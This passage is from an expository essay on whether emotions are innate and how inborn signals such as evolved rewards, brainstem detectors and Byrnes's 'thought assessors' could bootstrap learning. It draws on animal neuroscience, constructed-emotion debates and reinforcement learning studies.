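Later researchers looked for a closer connection with emotion through appraisal theory, which treats emotions as the results of evaluating events. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, list dimensions that these theories use, including how new an event is, whether it matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or hinders those goals, and how well the person can cope with it. Each emotion has its own pattern of appraisals. In anger, for example, a person judges that something harms their goals, holds someone responsible, and feels some power to act. Moerland and colleagues add that appraisal theories have trouble explaining where the appraisals come from and how they relate to evolution.

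Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva (2015) used simulated evolution to search for useful reward signals for reinforcement learning agents. Such agents already track quantities such as how often they have been in a situation and how much reward they expect there. The program combined quantities like these into formulas for an extra reward, kept the formulas whose agents did best on a separate measure of fitness, and varied them to produce new ones. A small set of signals proved most useful, including in environments where they had not evolved. Sequeira and colleagues found that these signals resembled appraisals that emotion theorists had already described.

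The evolved signals resemble individual appraisals fairly well. A signal that is high in unfamiliar situations and declines with each visit is a reasonable measure of novelty, and a signal based on expected reward has something in common with judging whether an event helps or hinders a goal. But the researchers chose the inputs, and almost any formula built from visit counts and expected rewards will resemble some appraisal, because the list of appraisals covers most of what a learner could want to know about an event. The resemblance would be more convincing if people who didn't know which formulas had won could match the winning formulas to appraisals more easily than the losing ones.

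The match is much weaker for whole emotions. Anger requires someone to blame, but a measure of novelty or expected reward doesn't identify anyone to blame. A novelty signal also fits curiosity at least as well as it fits any emotion. Moerland and colleagues pair appraisal with intrinsic reward throughout their survey, but they present this pairing as an assumption.

An agent can inherit the formulas, but a signal based on expected reward or another learned prediction can't start the agent's learning. A novelty signal could, because everything is new to a newborn.

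### Limited learners and small worlds

A reward that differs from fitness helps only because the learner is limited, just as a taste helped the animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model only because its knowledge was flawed. A planner that had unlimited time and memory and knew how likely each environment was could work out which behaviour gives the highest average fitness, and a reward other than fitness could not improve on that. In the hungry-thirsty world, it would go to the water even without a penalty for thirst, because it would know that it couldn't eat otherwise.

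The agents in the experiment had no model of the world and could learn only from what happened to them over 75,000 steps. The best reward for them might be a poor one for an agent that lived longer or could plan, which is why A appears in the formula. For the same reason, we can't use the size of the gain in a grid world to estimate how much a real infant gains from its inborn rewards.

Singh and colleagues also simplified evolution. Their computer tried every candidate reward, whereas natural selection works with whatever mutations occur and may never reach the best reward. They chose the measure of fitness themselves. Hamidi and Deacon object to describing evolution as maximizing anything, since organisms only have to be viable enough to reproduce.

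The simulated worlds are tiny. The hungry-thirsty agent has 36 possible locations and four possible bodily states, and its designers gave it reliable signals for hunger and thirst. An animal's genes also have to build the sensors that produce such signals, so these experiments can't solve Sutskever's puzzle about the desire for good standing.

More recent simulations model evolution more realistically. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents are born, learn from inherited rewards, and pass those rewards to their offspring with mutations. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents could survive no matter what they valued. When food was sparser and moved from time to time, agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. The rewards for less important foods were also less stable than those for normal food, which suggests that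 selection shapes an inborn reward precisely only when that reward matters a lot. Bailey (2025) extends this work to rewards that keep evolving in an open-ended environment.

The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes much larger grid worlds, in which tens of thousands of agents interact over millions of time steps. The researchers varied the size of the world and what the agents could sense, such as nearby squares or the direction they were facing. But these agents have no reward signal, so the study can show which behaviours evolve in a large population but not whether such a population would evolve anything like fear for its young to learn from.

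## Whether emotions are innate

Simulated agents inherit their rewards because a programmer arranged it, so they can't show whether animals inherit emotions. Three kinds of result from animal studies would count as evidence that they do. An emotion might appear before the animal has had any experience that could have taught it. It might appear in animals raised without that experience. Or researchers might produce the emotion by stimulating a brain circuit when nothing in the surroundings calls for it.

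Any one of these kinds of evidence can mislead. An innate emotion can be missing at birth because it matures later. An animal raised alone can still learn from its own body and its cage. Stimulating an adult's brain shows which cells can produce a response, but not whether learning shaped them. Stimulating a pianist's brain might in principle make her fingers play part of a scale, although she had to learn it. The case that an emotion is innate is much stronger when several kinds of evidence agree.

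In *Affective Neuronal Selection*, Toronchuk and Ellis (2013) set a stricter standard, with seven criteria for an inborn emotion system. For example, the system should have clear triggers, typical behaviour, its own pattern of brain pathways and chemistry, and counterparts in related species. They add that a speculative evolutionary explanation isn't enough.

Newborn babies show some signs of emotion. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) describes studies in which newborns gaped at bitter tastes, and one in which they told surprised, happy and sad faces apart and copied them. But a baby can copy a sad face without being sad, and gaping at a bitter taste may be only a reflex. The better evidence comes from other mammals.

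### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that all mammals are born with seven emotional systems, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. He used capitals because everyday words such as "anger" also cover the thoughts people have when angry. In the park, FEAR would make the girl run from the dog, and PANIC would make her cry if she lost sight of her father. CARE would make him pick her up. SEEKING is more general and makes an animal explore and look for what it needs. Panksepp put hunger and thirst in a separate category, so his theory distinguishes emotions from drives.

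Much of Panksepp's evidence comes from electrically stimulating the brain. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, Panksepp (2011) reports that stimulating the FEAR circuits produces similar fearful behaviour in rats, cats and primates. These circuits lie below the cortex, in corresponding places in every vertebrate that researchers have tested. People who receive this stimulation report feelings that generally match the animals' behaviour.

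The electrical stimulation does more than trigger a reflex, because animals also learn to seek or escape it, as they would a reward or punishment. Panksepp adds that the deep brain regions need the least current to produce this effect. This matters for the claim that emotions start learning, because it suggests that one inborn circuit can both make an animal act and lead it to learn what to pursue or avoid.

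Studies of PLAY have also tested the effect of experience. Young rats play by wrestling, and researchers often measure this by counting pins, in which one rat holds another on its back. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp (1992) housed 15-day-old rats with their mother and other young rats, with other young rats only, or alone. At 24 days, they moved every rat to its own cage, then watched pairs with the same upbringing. The rats that had lived alone since day 15 played as often as the others and touched their partner's back more, which is how rats invite each other to play. In a maze with company down one arm and food down the other, they chose company more often than the rats that had stayed with their mother and other young rats.

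This is good evidence that rats don't have to learn to want to play. It isn't conclusive, because even the isolated rats had spent their first 15 days in a litter.

Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues tested whether play depends on the cortex by removing all of it from some newborn rats and only the frontal or parietal part from others (*Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, 1994). Siviy and Panksepp damaged two parts of the thalamus, which lies below the cortex, in an experiment with 54 young rats (*Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*).

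| Operation | Effect on pinning |
|---|---|
| Whole cortex removed, both rats | About 50% less |
| Whole cortex removed, partner intact | No difference from intact rats |
| Frontal cortex removed | No reduction |
| Parietal cortex removed | 65% less |
| Dorsomedial thalamus damaged | 33% less |
| Parafascicular area of the thalamus damaged | 73% less |

Rats without a cortex invited play as often as intact rats and played just as vigorously. They pinned each other less, but Panksepp and colleagues thought this was because the rats moved differently and felt touch less well. Experiments on rats without a parietal cortex, which processes touch, support this explanation. Numbing these rats' backs stopped pinning altogether, whereas numbing intact rats' backs only reduced it.

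The experiment shows that the wish to play doesn't come from the cortex, but it can't show that rats have this wish without learning it, because other parts of the brain learn too. The isolation experiment is better evidence on that point.

Children born without a cortex show emotion. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites a review by Bjorn Merker, who writes that these children smile and laugh when they are pleased, and fuss, arch their backs and cry when they aren't.

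The evidence for some of Panksepp's systems is stronger than the evidence for his list as a whole. Toronchuk and Ellis add disgust and a system for dominance and rank. SEEKING is so broad that it may be a general motivation system rather than an emotion. *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, says that no mammal would leave the nest without SEEKING. Even if that is true, early learning might depend on something closer to curiosity than to fear or affection.

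### The variety of cells deep in the brain

More recent evidence comes from counts of cell types in the mouse brain, such as the one Marblestone cites. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, took samples from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They measured which genes were active in nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei and sorted similar nuclei into 4,998 groups, 97% of which were types of neuron. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the brainstem, the pons and medulla.

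Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 groups in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. The cortex and related structures had only a moderate number of groups, although they are 4 to 15 times as large as the other major regions.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the first of these studies, have since proposed an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They adopt the researcher Steven Byrnes's distinction between a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. They argue that the learning subsystem can grow by adding copies of the same units, because experience determines what each copy learns. The steering subsystem handles many unrelated tasks that evolution had to specify one by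 one, so it needs many specialised cells.

They express the difference as a power law:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^k

Here c is a constant, and k is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if k were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k were 1.2.

Chen and Macosko interpret the steering subsystem as the animal's reward function. They compare it to the rule that gives a chess program +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program learns all its strategies from that rule. An animal needs a much longer list of rewards and penalties, and Chen and Macosko's list includes pain, thirst, itch, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment. They cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents act thirsty or nauseous, and cases in which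 people felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus.

The number of cell types is weaker evidence for this than the stimulation experiments, because these regions also control reflexes, whose circuits don't have to reward anything. Chen and Macosko's own examples of tasks that need specialised cells include swallowing, which must coordinate dozens of muscles without interfering with breathing.

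Yao and colleagues also suggest that much of the variety could come from the many small, dissimilar subregions in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. They think these areas serve ancient survival functions and that their cell types have changed little during evolution. Chen and Macosko think instead that evolution keeps adding new types there. They also call the types highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found smaller differences in gene activity between them than between types in the cortex, and caution that some groups of cells may not be true types. But Yao and colleagues may also have missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, because large neurons are easily damaged when researchers separate the cells.

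### Loneliness in mice

One circuit in the hypothalamus fits the theory more closely. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together during the reunion. After five days apart, an hour together returned their behaviour to normal.

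Liu and colleagues found neurons in the hypothalamus that became active when a mouse was alone and quickly fell silent when it had company. Restraining a mouse or depriving it of food did not activate them. Liu and colleagues then used light to switch the neurons on and off:

- When they activated the neurons in ten mice that already had company, the mice became more sociable.
- When they activated them in one of two chambers, eight mice avoided that chamber, which suggests that the activity feels bad or at least works as a punishment.
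- When they silenced them in eight isolated mice, the mice showed less interest in company at the reunion.

The neurons therefore seem to do much of what an emotion does according to the theory. They respond to a particular situation, push the animal towards a particular remedy, and produce a signal the animal can learn from.

Mice seem to detect company mainly through touch. The study's preprint, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, reports that gentle touch activates a second group of neurons, which inhibits the first. This partly answers Sutskever's question about how genes could specify a social desire. Genes can connect touch sensors to a circuit that makes a lack of touch aversive, even though nothing in the body detects companionship directly. Good standing with others is harder to detect, because a mouse also feels touch when another mouse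 attacks it.

The mice had lived with their sisters before the experiment, so they could have learned to miss them. Some evidence, however, points to genes. Six strains of mice differed greatly in how strongly they reacted to isolation. The strain that reacted most is normally blind, but restoring its sight did not change its reaction. Ikemoto and Panksepp's isolated rats were also keener on company than rats raised in families, although the isolated rats had had little company. A more direct test would be to activate these neurons in mice that had grown up alone and see whether the mice approached the first mouse they met.

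It is also debatable whether this state is an emotion. Liu and colleagues compare it to hunger and thirst because it builds up with deprivation and fades once the animal has had enough. But a lonely mouse lacks company rather than something inside its body, so the state is not clearly an emotion or a bodily need like hunger.

### Barrett's theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks people aren't born with fear or anger. In her theory, the brain's main function is to regulate the body, partly by anticipating what it will need. People sense the state of their bodies as general feelings that vary in pleasantness and arousal. The brain interprets these feelings with learned concepts to produce an emotion such as fear. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 article, explains that in constructionist theories, these concepts come from a person's own past, from other people,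 or from both. Barrett and Lida explain emotion with the same hypotheses they use for memory, perception and behaviour, so on their account emotion needs no separate mechanism.

On this view, the bark made the girl feel bad and agitated. She was afraid only if her brain interpreted that feeling as fear, using a concept she may have learned from earlier frights and from parents who asked whether she was scared. As a newborn, she would have felt bad and agitated but not afraid.

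Barrett's supporters point out that researchers have struggled to find a distinctive physical pattern for each emotion. Van Heijst and colleagues describe a review of brain-imaging studies that found no single region specific to fear, disgust, anger or sadness. Other reviews found distinct but heavily overlapping patterns of brain activity. Anger in general has no specific pattern of bodily responses, but some narrower kinds do, such as anger in self-defence.

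Brain scans may be too coarse to show whether an emotion has specialised cells. Liu's two groups of neurons have opposite effects but sit in the same small part of the hypothalamus, so an ordinary scan probably wouldn't distinguish them. Scans haven't found a region for fear in people, but that doesn't rule out specialised cells for it.

Barrett's supporters also cite studies of how people sort photographs of faces. Americans sorted them into the standard Western emotions more consistently than people from remote societies did. This is good evidence that culture affects how people classify expressions, but weaker evidence about what a baby does when something frightens it. The evidence on words is also mixed. In one experiment, American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in other languages but not in English, and giving them names for the categories didn't help.

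### LeDoux's survival circuits

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his research on how rats learn to respond to threats, accepts that animals have inborn circuits for defence, feeding, drinking, keeping warm and reproducing. He calls them survival circuits. They can detect a threat, make the animal freeze or run, and help it learn, but he doesn't think they produce fear. He reserves that word for the conscious feeling of being in danger, which he thinks depends on the cortex and on what a person knows. He praised *The Psychological Construction of Emotion*, a book that Barrett co-edited, as an alternative to the search for "innate modules that unleash feelings".

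Some experiments support separating reactions from conscious experience. In one that van Heijst and colleagues describe, people saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, immediately followed by a neutral face. They weren't aware of the first face, but their facial muscles still reacted differently to happy and angry ones. However, a slight facial movement is much simpler than running to a parent, and the experiment doesn't show that a whole episode of fear could happen without any feeling.

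Panksepp thought that the deep circuits produce the feelings as well as the behaviour. He argued that if feelings came from the cortex, stimulating the cortex should be the easiest way to reward or punish an animal, but stimulating the deeper regions does this much more easily. LeDoux's supporters can reply that stimulation can change what an animal does later without the animal feeling anything, and neither side can check this directly because animals can't report what they feel.

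David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs reply that scientists can identify an emotion by what it does, whether or not the animal feels it. In an experiment from Anderson's laboratory, a shadow passed repeatedly over hungry fruit flies as they fed. The flies left their food and took some time to return, longer when there had been more shadows. A simple reflex would have ended with the shadow. Anderson and Adolphs can therefore call the flies' state an emotion, or at least a primitive form of one, while leaving open whether a fly feels anything.

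Barrett objects that this approach relies on philosophical assumptions about what counts as an emotion. She also says psychologists turned to function a century ago because they too had failed to find a distinct physical pattern for each emotion. Her objection is stronger against calling the flies' state "fear" than against the finding that they have a lasting defensive state.

### The latest exchange

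Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by proposing that theories of inborn emotions mostly explain emotion (the body's response to an event), while Barrett's theory mostly explains feeling (how the mind represents that response). Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected this in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, arguing that dividing emotion into objective physical states and subjective feelings misrepresents Barrett's theory.

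Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, replied that the two theories could still complement each other. They gave the example of the smile. People and several other primate species draw back their lips to appease an aggressor, but people also smile for many other reasons. An expression can therefore have an inherited function without always indicating the same feeling.

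Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. He says Barrett has mainly argued against the view that everyday concepts such as "anger" correspond exactly to inborn programs. That view could be false even if inborn programs exist, because the word "anger" might cover several of them, or only part of one.

A more recent dispute is about whether emotions supply goals at all. The psychologist Agnes Moors thinks that most of what people call emotion is just the pursuit of goals, and that science could do without emotion as a separate category. In *Author Reply* (2026), she responds to five commentaries, several of them critical of that conclusion. If Moors is right, the girl ran because she already had the goal of staying safe, and no inborn emotion is needed to explain where that goal came from.

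### What each view leaves of the theory

If LeDoux is right, most of the theory still holds, with "survival circuits" in place of "emotions". The theory is about what emotions do, and survival circuits can do the same things. An inborn defensive circuit could still make the girl go to her father and lead her to learn to avoid dogs, whether or not she consciously felt afraid. But LeDoux's survival circuits include those for feeding and drinking as well as defence. If emotions and drives are both survival circuits, it is no longer clear what it means to say that emotions *rather than* drives start learning.

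On Barrett's view, much less is innate. A newborn would start with a general sense of good and bad and some degree of arousal. That could still be enough to start learning, since a single negative score for a bite could teach the girl to stay away from dogs. But her fear would result from that learning, so it couldn't have started it. Rolls objects that Barrett doesn't base her theory on rewards and punishers, so it also needs an account of how the general feeling guides action.

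A child born with only a single good-or-bad signal would also have to learn by trial and error whether to run away, fight back or look for company when something is wrong. The animal evidence suggests that inborn signals are more specific. Panksepp reports that animals can tell some kinds of rewarding stimulation apart, and the neurons Liu studied respond to isolation but not to hunger or restraint. Barrett could accept these findings and deny that a lonely mouse has the emotion people call loneliness, but the mouse would still have an inborn signal that makes it look for company.

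## How inborn signals direct early learning

A mouse may be born with a signal that makes it look for company, but it still has to learn to recognise its sisters. Experiments on monkeys and young birds have separated the inborn and learned parts of such behaviour.

### Learning to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are terrified of snakes. Most laboratory-reared monkeys aren't, but they soon learn this fear if they watch a wild-reared monkey panic at a snake. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys could learn to fear any object this way.

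Researchers needed a monkey that seemed as frightened of flowers as of snakes, so they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake in the film. The monkey's behaviour was identical in both versions, but it appeared to panic at a smaller toy snake in one and at silk flowers in the other.

In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-reared monkeys each had to reach over an object in an open box to get food. Cook and Mineka timed each reach for up to a minute and counted signs of fear, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and jumping back. At first, the monkeys reached over toy snakes or flowers about as quickly as over wooden blocks. Over the next few weeks, each monkey watched 144 one-minute scenes of fear, either all with snakes or all with flowers. Afterwards, the snake group took longer to reach over toy snakes and showed more fear, while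 the flower group reached over flowers as quickly as before.

In the second experiment, 20 other monkeys saw films with both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Half saw a monkey panic at the crocodile and stay calm with the rabbit, and the others saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile, while the second learned to fear neither toy. Seeing any frightened monkey therefore isn't enough to make monkeys nervous of crocodiles, since the second group saw as much fear and as much of the crocodile. Inattention to flowers doesn't explain the first result either, because monkeys in an earlier experiment learned about as quickly when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did.

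These monkeys had inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about dangers that kill without warning would lead us to expect them to inherit the fear itself. In the formula for prediction error, a snake's value started near 0, but the learning rate was high when fear coincided with a snake and close to 0 when it coincided with a flower.

Distress at another monkey's fear seems to be the signal that starts this learning. In other experiments, Mineka and Cook found that observers were more distressed when the monkey they watched was more frightened. All the observers were distressed in the first session, but only those who could see the snake stayed distressed in later ones. One session was enough for monkeys to acquire the fear.

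The distress may not be inborn. The monkeys in the 1989 experiments were between 4 and 17 years old, so they'd had time to learn what another monkey's fear means. The experiments show an inborn bias in learning, but because the monkeys weren't infants, they don't show that an infant's first lessons depend on it.

It is also unclear what the monkeys recognised. People tend to fear an animal more the slimier it seems and the more suddenly it moves, but the toys were dry and still. Cook and Mineka thought this was evidence against explanations based on sliminess or sudden movement, but not proof that monkeys inherit a complete picture of a snake. They suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but have never preyed on monkeys. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, later proposed that mammals have an evolved fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds automatically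 to ancient dangers and is largely beyond conscious control.

### Learning whom to follow

Soon after hatching, a chick or gosling learns to follow its mother, a process called filial imprinting. A gosling separated from its mother may instead follow another animal, a boot, or a box. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the critical period for geese as 13 to 16 hours after hatching.

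In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues at Cambridge hatched chicks in the dark and later let them choose between a stuffed hen and a box. The chicks tended to approach the hen, though they had never seen either object. This preference developed only if the chicks had first had some handling or exercise, such as running in a wheel in the dark. But running in a wheel can't teach a chick what a hen looks like, so by Khalidi's test the preference is innate. It is also crude, since the head and neck of another kind of animal can be enough to attract a chick.

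The researchers then damaged one region of the chicks' forebrain. The chicks no longer recognised an object they had been trained to follow, but they were still drawn to the hen. The inborn preference therefore seems to bring a chick close to its mother, and a separate learning process makes it follow her rather than another hen.

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, suggest that a duckling stores a template of its parent and uses it to produce goals that help it develop skills such as foraging. This is bootstrapping, in which early learning helps later learning, but it isn't clear that the process starts from an emotion. A chick may feel something like affection for its mother, or it may only have an inborn tendency to approach a certain shape.

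### Concepts that genes can't locate

Snakes and hens have visible shapes, so an inborn circuit can detect them. For example, mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A circuit in the brainstem detects the shape and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

A friend has no characteristic shape. By the time the girl from the park is five, some cells in her cortex will be active when she thinks about friendship, but her experience will determine which ones. Her genes were fixed before that experience, so they can't have connected those particular cells to affection.

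Byrnes gives an example of how much learning a social emotion can require. Suppose your acquaintance Rita makes a political remark that implies she thinks you are stupid. To be hurt by this, you need to know who Rita is, understand the sentence and work out what it implies. All this knowledge is learned, but Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked and admired is inborn. How the learned knowledge gets connected to the inborn desire is the same problem that puzzled Sutskever. Byrnes calls it a symbol grounding problem, after an older question about how symbols come to refer to things in the world.

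Learning the connection requires a signal that shows when the brain has got it right. A theory that says the brain learns the connection must also explain where this signal comes from.

### A simple detector that trains a learner

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) describes a program with such a signal, built by the computer scientists Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. They wanted it to learn to recognise hands and tell where people are looking. Infants start to follow another person's gaze at about three to six months. Hands are hard for a computer to learn to recognise because they are small and constantly change shape.

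The program started with a detector for what Ullman and colleagues call a mover event, in which something moving makes something still move or change. It divided each frame of a video into small squares and looked for this sequence:

1. A square is still for at least two seconds.
2. Movement enters the square and leaves it within a second.
3. The square is still again for at least two seconds.
4. It looks different from before.

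When a hand picks up a cup from a table, the square that contained the cup goes through all four steps. A ball rolling across the table doesn't trigger the detector, because the squares it crosses look the same afterwards as they did before. The detector works without recognising hands, cups or any other object.

The program treated the area around each mover event as a picture of a hand, and it was right about 65% of the time. It learned its first hand detector from 2,500 of these pictures. Of the things this detector identified as hands, 97% were hands, but it found only 2% of all the hands in the videos, mostly those holding something.

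The program then improved by following each hand for up to two seconds, which gave it examples of the hand opening and turning, and by learning where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. It could use a hand's expected position to learn an unfamiliar shape, or a familiar shape to learn an unusual position. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a program trained on hands labelled by people.

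Mover events also helped the program learn about gaze, since people usually look at an object as they reach for it. At each event, it stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the object. The researchers trained it on videos of seven people and tested it on an eighth, repeating this until each of the eight had been the test case. It judged the direction of gaze in 807 pictures almost as accurately as two human observers did.

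Ullman and colleagues compared mover events with other ways of finding possible hands:

| What the program looked for | Share of the 2,500 best candidates that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Strong movement of any kind | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Visually striking areas | 0.5% |
| Areas likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

A detector trained on videos of one's own hands also did much worse. At the same cautious setting, it was right about 15% of the time, compared with 97% for the detector trained on mover events.

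The model shows that a crude detector can be enough to start learning about something complicated from only about an hour of video, but not that the detector is necessary. The methods in the table date from 2012 or earlier, and far larger systems have since learned to recognise hands from millions of pictures. The program also had a ready-made face detector. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born able to detect mover events or learn to do so very early.

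There is better evidence that babies are born with a bias towards faces. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) cite studies in which newborns, and even third-trimester fetuses, preferred face-like patterns. They think a simple detector below the cortex directs the baby's eyes to faces, so that the cortex receives more faces to learn from. Marblestone and colleagues suggest such a detector might respond to something as simple as two dots above a line.

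None of these detectors has to be an emotion. A mover event isn't good or bad, and the program learned to recognize hands without any reward or any goal of having one nearby. An inborn signal can therefore start learning without supplying a goal.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the harder problem of connecting learned concepts to inborn emotions in a similar way. *Two subsystems* (2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which mostly doesn't. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of a human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first but improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It follows inborn rules, such as producing goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards and other signals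 that train the learning subsystem. It can also act alone, as when a mouse runs from a bird.

Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem can reward a person for high social status, even though it has no concept of status. To explain how, he proposes circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls thought assessors. Each learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do. The girl's fright in the park shows how this could work.

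A girl is in the park with her father when a dog barks. Her steering subsystem detects a sudden loud noise and makes her heart race, without needing to recognise the dog. At the same time, cells in her cortex represent the dog, the park and her father. Many cortical cells connect to a thought assessor that predicts when her heart will race. Because it failed to predict this fright, its connections from the active cells strengthen. When those cells are active again and nothing frightening happens, the connections weaken.

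This simplified version uses invented numbers. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the strengths of the connections from the concepts she has in mind. After each event, the strength of each of those connections changes by a quarter of the difference between what happened (1 if her heart raced, 0 if it didn't) and the prediction.

| Event | Prediction | Heart raced? | Dog | Park | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
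| A dog barks at her in the park, with her father there | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| She spends a quiet afternoon in the park with him | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| They spend another quiet afternoon there | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A dog barks at her elsewhere, without him | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The assessor has begun to connect the dog in particular with her racing heart. Once this connection is strong enough, seeing or thinking of a dog makes the assessor signal that her heart is about to race, and the steering subsystem can start the reaction without a bark. That reaction can train further connections. If she is frightened whenever she thinks of the neighbour's dog, she may also come to fear the neighbour's garden.

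Her genes only had to determine which reaction the assessor predicts and where its output goes, not which cells would represent dogs. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. One predicts how good or bad things will be overall, much like a value, and others predict specific reactions such as crying or goosebumps.

If a prediction of fear can cause fear, and the assessor learns from whether fear occurs, then the prediction will always seem correct and the girl will never stop being afraid. Byrnes therefore supposes that the steering subsystem can override the prediction. In his example, an inborn rule makes a young child afraid when an unfamiliar adult comes close, unless her assessors predict comfort. The first time she meets her aunt, they make no such prediction, so she is frightened. Her aunt stays and plays with her, and after a while other inborn circuits calm her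 because nothing bad has happened. The assessors learn from this and predict play and comfort at the next visit.

Byrnes also applies the idea to imprinting. In his account, a crude detector in a gosling's brainstem finds something that looks roughly like a mother during the critical period, and an assessor learns its exact appearance. The assessor then stops learning, and from then on the gosling gets a reward for being near whatever matches. Byrnes says he hasn't read the research deeply enough to know whether this is correct, but it fits the Cambridge experiments, in which chicks lost the learned recognition but kept the inborn preference.

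Social emotions need a further step because they often depend on what someone else feels. Byrnes suggests that the idea of another person being punched in the stomach activates some of the same cells as the idea of being punched yourself, so it produces a weak, brief signal in the assessor that predicts a flinch. He thinks the steering subsystem can use such signals as evidence of other people's feelings. In envy, for example, a sign that someone else is happy would produce a negative reward if you weren't happy yourself. Shame could work similarly if the girl imagined her father's disappointment and an inborn circuit reacted to it.

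### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes has worked out his ideas about laughter in more detail than most of his other examples. According to his *A Theory of Laughter* (2024), laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals fight and chase each other as practice for real fights and escapes, and a signal that they aren't serious makes a real fight less likely. He proposes that the steering subsystem produces laughter when two conditions hold:

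- It has some evidence that the situation is dangerous, or that a lot is at stake.
- It has stronger evidence that the situation is safe.

An earlier version also required company. Byrnes dropped this after an autistic reader told him that it didn't match their experience.

When the girl's father tickles her neck, the touch on a vulnerable spot startles her, which counts as evidence of danger. She laughs because his presence is also evidence of safety. If a stranger grabbed her neck, she would scream because there would be signs of danger without signs of safety. If her father tickles too hard, the signs of danger become too strong and she pushes his hand away. She can't tickle herself because she expects her own touch and isn't startled by it.

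The touch has this effect without any learning, but she had to learn that her father is safe. As she gets older, she can learn signs of danger too. Embarrassment, confusion or a rude word can make her heart beat faster, though none of them would have affected her as a baby. When this happens among friends, she may laugh. Marblestone adds in Asterisk that a thought assessor could learn to predict which situations lead to laughter. Each laugh could then help train the cortex to recognise what is playful or friendly.

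Jokes require two thoughts in quick succession. Byrnes suspects a single thought can't suggest both danger and safety. But thoughts can change several times a second, while the body takes a second or two to calm down, so the effects of two thoughts can overlap. In one well-known joke, a hunter phones for help because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and he shoots his friend. "Make sure he's dead" means "check" in an emergency but "kill it" on a hunt. Byrnes thinks listeners switch between the alarming emergency and the ordinary hunt, and laugh while they still feel the effects of both.

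Several observations fit the claim that laughter began with play. Rats chirp at a high pitch when people tickle them, and chimpanzees laugh when tickled or chased. *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self* traces human laughter to the heavy breathing of physical play. Most laughter in conversation isn't about jokes. In one study, only 10% to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh were even slightly funny, and typical remarks included "Can I join you?"

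These observations support the link with play more than they support Byrnes's two conditions. One reader commenting on *A theory of laughter* offered the counterexample of a car stopping just in time to avoid hitting them, which involves danger and then safety but isn't funny. Byrnes replied that people don't feel safe so soon after a near miss. Another reader pointed out that new lovers giggle without being in danger. Byrnes replied that being newly in love is exciting, and that he should perhaps have written "physiological arousal" instead of "danger". If the conditions are this flexible, it is hard to think of a laugh they couldn't explain. Byrnes accepts that readers could fairly accuse him of making the theory unfalsifiable.

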